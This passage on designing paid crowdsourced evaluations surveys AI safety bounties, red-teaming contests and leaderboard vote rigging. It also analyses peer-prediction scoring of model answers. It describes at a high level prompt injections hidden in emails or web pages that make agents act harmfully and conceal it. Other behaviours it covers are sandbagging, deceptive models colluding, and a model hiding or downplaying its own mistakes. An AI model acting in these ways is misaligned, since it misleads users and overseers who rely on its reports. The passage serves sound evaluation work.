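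A sponsor with little money for checks should spend it where a false submission would change a decision. Before deciding whether to release M, it can use the leave-one-out method to find the submissions whose removal would move the belief across 0.25, and trace those. But if Dan has submitted two forged extracts from different accounts, removing them one at a time may miss both, just as leave-one-out credit missed the value of a duplicated extract. The sponsor therefore also has to remove groups of submissions that might share a source, which again raises the problem of identifying them.

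## Use in crowdsourced alignment evaluation

AI companies and governments already pay members of the public to test models, but they rarely base the payment on how much a finding changes someone's probability estimate. Most programmes pay a fixed sum for a failure that fits a description. The best-known leaderboard relies on unpaid votes.

### Bounties for safety failures

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security holes. One category covers hijacked agents (models that act on a user's behalf). An outsider plants text that the agent will read, and the agent then leaks data or does something harmful. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, are out of scope. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse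 and Safety Risks*. The company's security bounty now pays up to $172,000, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

OpenAI's private *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) pays for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five test questions. Participants had to keep their findings confidential. In July, OpenAI raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme ongoing.

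Anthropic held a public challenge in February 2025 to test a filter on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats in about a week. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks. In a later bounty, Anthropic asked people to attack filters it hadn't yet released, so their findings could still affect the release.

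### Red-teaming contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs large contests in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with a $171,800 prize pool, which rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists experts from the British and American government AI institutes as the judges. In Gray Swan's final table, five people tied on 924 successes and were ranked by speed. The fourth-place finisher earned the most, $9,262, mainly from prizes other than the one for final rank.

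A later contest tested something closer to the claim about M. Participants hid instructions in emails, web pages or code files. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and, in nearly all the scenarios, did not mention it in its final message to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prize pool was $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack.

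The organisers removed duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the text, which catches only exact copies. If each successful attack earns money, contributors could get paid for resubmitting an old attack with one character changed.

All 13 models failed at least once. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the American institute CAISI, adds that attacks on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. This is a good reason to pay more for an attack that breaks a robust model, since it is likely to work on several others.

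The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of this contest between late 2025 and August 2026. In October, Gray Swan launched a $300,000 challenge with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that fewer people can now do this work. The best performer on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots, but attacking an agent takes more technical skill. A sponsor who keeps paying the same amount per discovery should therefore expect fewer discoveries as models improve.

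Most of these programmes test whether an outsider can misuse a model, whereas the claim about M concerns how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's 2025 contest for its open model gpt-oss-20b left more room for findings about such behaviour. It offered a $500,000 prize pool for "novel" vulnerabilities (Weedon, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, 2025) and drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries (MCML, *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge*, 2025). One commended entry studied "evaluation-aware sandbagging", where a model underperforms when it appears to be under test (ndurner, *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*).

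### Leaderboards and public votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. By June 2026 its paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year, as Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

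Arena has also added an alignment ranking, which measures whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The last of these is very close to what M is accused of. In the first version, OpenAI models took several of the top places, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena presents itself as a neutral third party, although it sells evaluations to the companies that make the models.

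An ordinary vote is weak evidence about hidden mistakes. A visitor who sees M's cheerful closing message but not the failed test may well prefer M to a model that admits a failure.

People can also rig the votes. The simplest way is to recognise the target model from its answers and always vote for it, but with more than 190 models on the site, the target appeared in only about 1% of new comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) relies on votes between two other models, which also affect the target's rank. Using about 1.7 million past votes, the researchers improved a model's rank with only hundreds of rigged ones. *InterPol* (2026) simulates an attacker who has to recognise only four models: the target and the three that led the ranking at the start.

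Some ways of manipulating a leaderboard don't require dishonest votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) shows how to help a model by nominating suitable competitors or by writing prompts in a language that favours it. Working out the best choice for each of 55 models took less than five minutes on one processor. The researchers expect these effects on boards with about 100,000 votes, but Arena's main text board has more than 5 million and would take more effort to manipulate.

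Developers can select what they submit, too. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites Singh and colleagues' finding that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the best. Luck alone then raises the published score. In September, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gave the leading model a margin of error of 5 points. If M's developer tests ten equally good versions with that margin, the highest-scoring one will score about 4 points too high on average. That is more than the 2 points that separated seventh place from tenth in the November edition.

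*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) finds that, even without manipulation, removing a few votes can change which model ranks first. It also reports proposed defences against manipulation, including logins, limits on how often people vote and software that looks for malicious votes. None of these makes vote riggers lose money for moving the ranking the wrong way, as a deposit under the log score would.

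Companies have also asked the public how models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its own rules. Both projects collected opinions, so neither could pay people for correct answers.

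### Matching the payment to the claim

A sponsor should choose the payment rule according to what can settle the claim:

| Claim about M | What settles it | Payment that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A certain prompt makes M report a failed test as passed | Running the prompt again | Fixed bounty for each new kind of failure |
| M hides mistakes in more than 5% of long tasks | An audit of a random sample | Change in log score, with deposits and random audits |
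| M's users will publicly report a costly hidden mistake within six months of release | Waiting six months | Change in log score, paid at the end |
| M ought to mention mistakes that it has already fixed | Nothing | Flat fee for a considered opinion |

**Reproducible failures.** Paying for reproducible failures by the change in belief would be a mistake. Since contestants broke all 13 models, a sponsor might reasonably give a 98% probability to the claim that somebody can hijack M. With b at $100, a working attack would then earn only 100 × ln(1/0.98), or $2.02. A fixed bounty would be better, because the developer needs the attack itself to fix the weakness, however certain it already was that one existed.

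If M hides a mistake on a certain task 5% of the time, the failure doesn't meet a 50% reproduction threshold, although it could affect thousands of users. The sponsor could instead ask Ana how often the failure happens and score her estimate against repeated runs. Suppose the default estimate is 1%, Ana rightly says 5%, and the sponsor runs the task 400 times. At $10 per unit of log score, she expects to earn about $165. If she exaggerates to 20%, she expects to lose about $211.

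Payment by belief change works best for claims about measurable failure rates. These claims have definite answers, many people can hold useful evidence about them, and an audit costs enough that the sponsor wants a good estimate before ordering one. If reading a long task takes 15 minutes, reading a sample of 1,000 takes 250 hours.

Even that sample may be inconclusive. If M hid a mistake in 60 of the 1,000 tasks, the measured rate is 6%, with a 95% margin of about 1.5 points either way, so the true rate could still be below 5%. The sponsor should announce beforehand exactly what result will count as confirming the claim, so that contributors know they are forecasting the audit's result.

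*Stanford AIMS's Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, comes close to what a sponsor needs. Entrants wrote programs to predict whether an AI system would answer a question correctly, and the organisers used the Brier score to grade the predictions against unreleased records of the systems' answers. Entrants couldn't choose which systems they were scored on, so they couldn't enter only the easy cases. The rewards were authorship and a chance to present, not money.

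Those answers already existed, whereas a forecast about M's behavior after release may never be checked. If Ana's evidence raises the belief enough for the sponsor to hold M back, nobody sees how M would have behaved, and she gets only her deposit back. People with the most important warnings would then have the least reason to submit them. The sponsor could randomly choose some of the models it holds back, run a small, closely supervised trial of each, and scale up the payments on those.

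For value judgements, the sponsor should pay a flat fee, collect opinions from a suitable range of people and publish the disagreement. Multi-question peer prediction would put pressure on reviewers with minority views to answer like the majority. Suppose half of the sessions contain a mistake that M fixed without mentioning it. Seventy percent of reviewers call this hiding a mistake, and 30% don't. A reviewer in the minority answers "no" every time and earns nothing. If she adopts the majority's standard instead, she scores 0.50 when paired with a majority reviewer, which happens 70% of the time, and 0 otherwise. Her average score is then 0.35, which earns her $7 per session at $20 per point.

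The sponsor can still pay people to forecast the answer to a factual question, such as what share of M's users would want to hear about a mistake that has already been fixed. A survey can settle that question, but it can't establish what M ought to do.

### Scoring AI models against one another

Some questions have a correct answer that the available judges are too weak to check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to the answers of language models in such cases. Their method works as follows:

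1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question in full, including their reasoning.
2. The system takes one answer as the source and another as the target.
3. A separate model, the expert, computes how probable the target answer is, first without seeing the source and then after reading it.
4. The source earns log Pr(target | source) − log Pr(target).
5. The system repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and averages each participant's scores.

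A source that raises the target's probability from 0.10 to 0.30 earns 1.10, and one that lowers it from 0.10 to 0.05 loses 0.69. The expert doesn't need to know the right answer. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps the expert predict other answers, including their mistakes, more than a poorly informed answer helps it predict a better one. The method can also reward experts for reporting honest probabilities, but the experiments didn't use this.

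If all participants and experts start from the same prior, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for agents with different priors, drawn from a common population, if there are enough of them. If the two measures of variation in their formula add up to 1, and we allow a possible gain from lying of 0.1 and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, a question with four possible answers requires about 720 participants and 720 experts. Free text of up to about 1,000 characters requires nearly 800,000 of each. Meeting this requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with far fewer, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

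The researchers collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. They used the correct answers only to check the results, not for scoring. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer prediction score. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even with an expert of only 135 million parameters. Training on ratings from a language-model judge with 7 billion parameters did less well.

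Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. Language-model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. Their explanation is that a weak expert can't solve the question itself, so it relies more on the source, and a misleading source does more visible damage. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback.

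But a smaller expert wasn't always better. Depending on the pair of models, the honest version outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. For participants of up to 8 billion parameters, the scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.24 with correct answers, higher than those from any of the peer prediction experts. An expert of the same size had a correlation of −0.16. A sponsor whose model can understand the answers should probably use it as a judge rather than as a peer prediction expert.

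The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Many questions about whether a model behaved well are more like humanities questions than mathematics questions. The scores are also relative, so they might show that M is less truthful than a rival, but not whether M hides mistakes in 5% of its tasks.

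Collusion remains an unsolved problem. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter expert was more resistant to deception, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The proofs cover only one participant deviating alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave protection against groups to future work. Models can act as a group without communicating. If a sponsor asks four models from the same developer about M's session, and training has given three of them the same habit of covering up mistakes, most of the answers will be dishonest.

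### Rare failures

Serious alignment failures should be rare, and peer prediction pays very little for finding rare things. Suppose M hides a mistake in 2% of sessions. Each reviewer catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the clean sessions. With independent errors, the multi-question score is

2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × (0.90 − 0.02)² = 0.030.

The reviewers in the earlier example were right only 80% of the time, but they scored 0.18 because half of their sessions contained hidden mistakes. At $20 per point, they earn $3.60 per session, while the better reviewers earn 61 cents.

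The sponsor could restore the $3.60 by raising the rate to about $119 per point. But two accounts that base their answers on the first letter of M's closing message would then earn $59 each per session, because raising the rate increases the profit from collusion by the same factor.

Changing the mix of sessions would be better. If the sponsor adds known failures until half of the sessions contain one, the score rises to 0.39. The planted failures must look like real ones, and the sponsor must exclude them when estimating M's failure rate. They also let the sponsor check directly whether reviewers are doing their job, which makes peer scores less necessary.

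### Evidence from people who went looking for it

Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* states that participants "are incentivized to find what's novel". Payment for surprise gives contributors the same incentive, as does the discriminative score that Hossain and colleagues propose for test questions. All three help find failures, but the failures found this way don't show how common failure is.

In the contest with 272,000 attempts, 3.2% succeeded overall. Dziemian and colleagues warn that this isn't the real-world success rate. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, they chose which models and scenarios to work on, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. If more skilled people had entered, the rate could have risen without any change in the models.

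The same problem affects how much the extract from M's logs should move the belief. Suppose twenty people search independently and the sponsor pays only the first to find an extract. Someone is almost certain to find one if the claim is true, but the chance is still 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, if the claim is false. One extract should therefore raise the belief from 0.20 to only 0.22, which is below the release cutoff of 0.25. An AI system that assumes a single search would raise it to 0.60.

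To correct for this, the sponsor needs to know about the empty searches. Contributors have little reason to report them honestly for a bounty, but the sponsor can require everyone to use a search tool that records each query. Contest platforms already do something similar by logging failed attacks.

A complete record of contributors' searches still doesn't make those searches representative. Suppose database work makes up 10% of M's long tasks but half of the tasks contributors examine, and they find hidden mistakes in 10% of the database tasks and 2% of the others. Weighted by M's actual work, the rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%, well below the raw rate of 6% that seems to confirm the claim. This correction works only if contributors choose tasks at random within each type. If they pick database tasks that already look suspicious, the sponsor also has to model how they picked them, which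 is usually harder to do correctly than drawing a random sample.

### Judges with a blind spot or a stake

Peer scores reward reviewers for missing the same things. Suppose M hides mistakes in 10% of sessions, but half of these are of a kind that most reviewers never notice. Two reviewers who miss this kind but make no other errors always agree, and they score 0.095. Chloe catches both kinds, but her score against one of them is 0.090, so she earns slightly less for better work that takes more effort. Reviewers would therefore have no incentive to look for the second kind of failure, and the sponsor would never learn about it.

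This problem is almost built into using M to judge evidence about itself, and it can arise even if M has no motive to protect itself. If M's training treated vague closing messages as acceptable, M may not recognize one in the logs as a failure. The same applies when M judges a successor trained on similar data. If M does have a motive to protect itself, it can also make its failures look less serious or accept weak excuses for them.

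If M gives the extract too little weight when judging it, Ana also earns less for it, so the bias discourages people from submitting evidence against M. Ben can't easily correct the mistake, because M reads his submission too.

Companies have similar conflicts of interest. According to Turkmenportal, the jury for OpenAI's gpt-oss contest included the company's own experts as well as experts from other laboratories. AI companies have also sponsored contests to attack their own models. This is a sensible way to find and fix weaknesses, but a less sensible way to decide whether a product is safe to sell.

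An independent judge should come from a different developer and preferably have different training data. The benefit depends on whether its mistakes also differ. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they all make the same errors. Shared errors also make the verdict look more reliable than it is, because the judges agree. The sponsor can check whether the judges share errors by having people audit a random sample of their decisions, including unanimous ones.

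### Separate pay for discovery and measurement

Anthropic already tests its jailbreak filters in two ways. Anthropic reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past a prototype in its first bounty, and that in a separate test, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The bounty was meant to find attacks the company hadn't thought of, while the test measured how much the filters helped against a fixed set of attacks. A universal jailbreak could still exist when the measured rate is low, so a single bounty winner wouldn't contradict that rate.

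A sponsor could split its budget for M in the same way. It would use the discovery fund to pay, say, $500 for each new kind of hidden mistake that it can reproduce, but it would not estimate a rate from the number of claims. It would use the measurement fund to pay reviewers a flat fee to read a random sample of sessions with planted cases mixed in. The planted cases would show how many hidden mistakes the reviewers miss and how many clean sessions they wrongly flag.

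This second check can reverse the verdict. Suppose the reviewers flag 60 of the 1,000 genuine sessions, and the planted cases show that they catch 90% of hidden mistakes and wrongly flag 2% of clean sessions. The best estimate of M's true rate is

(0.06 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 4.5%.

M is above the 5% threshold by the raw count but below it by the corrected estimate. Contributors who forecast the audit's result need to know in advance which figure will determine their pay.

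The two funds can also reinforce each other. When Chloe finds a kind of concealment that reviewers usually miss, she earns the bounty and the sponsor adds examples of it to the next set of planted cases. Reviewers then have a reason to learn to recognise it, and it can be counted in the next audit.
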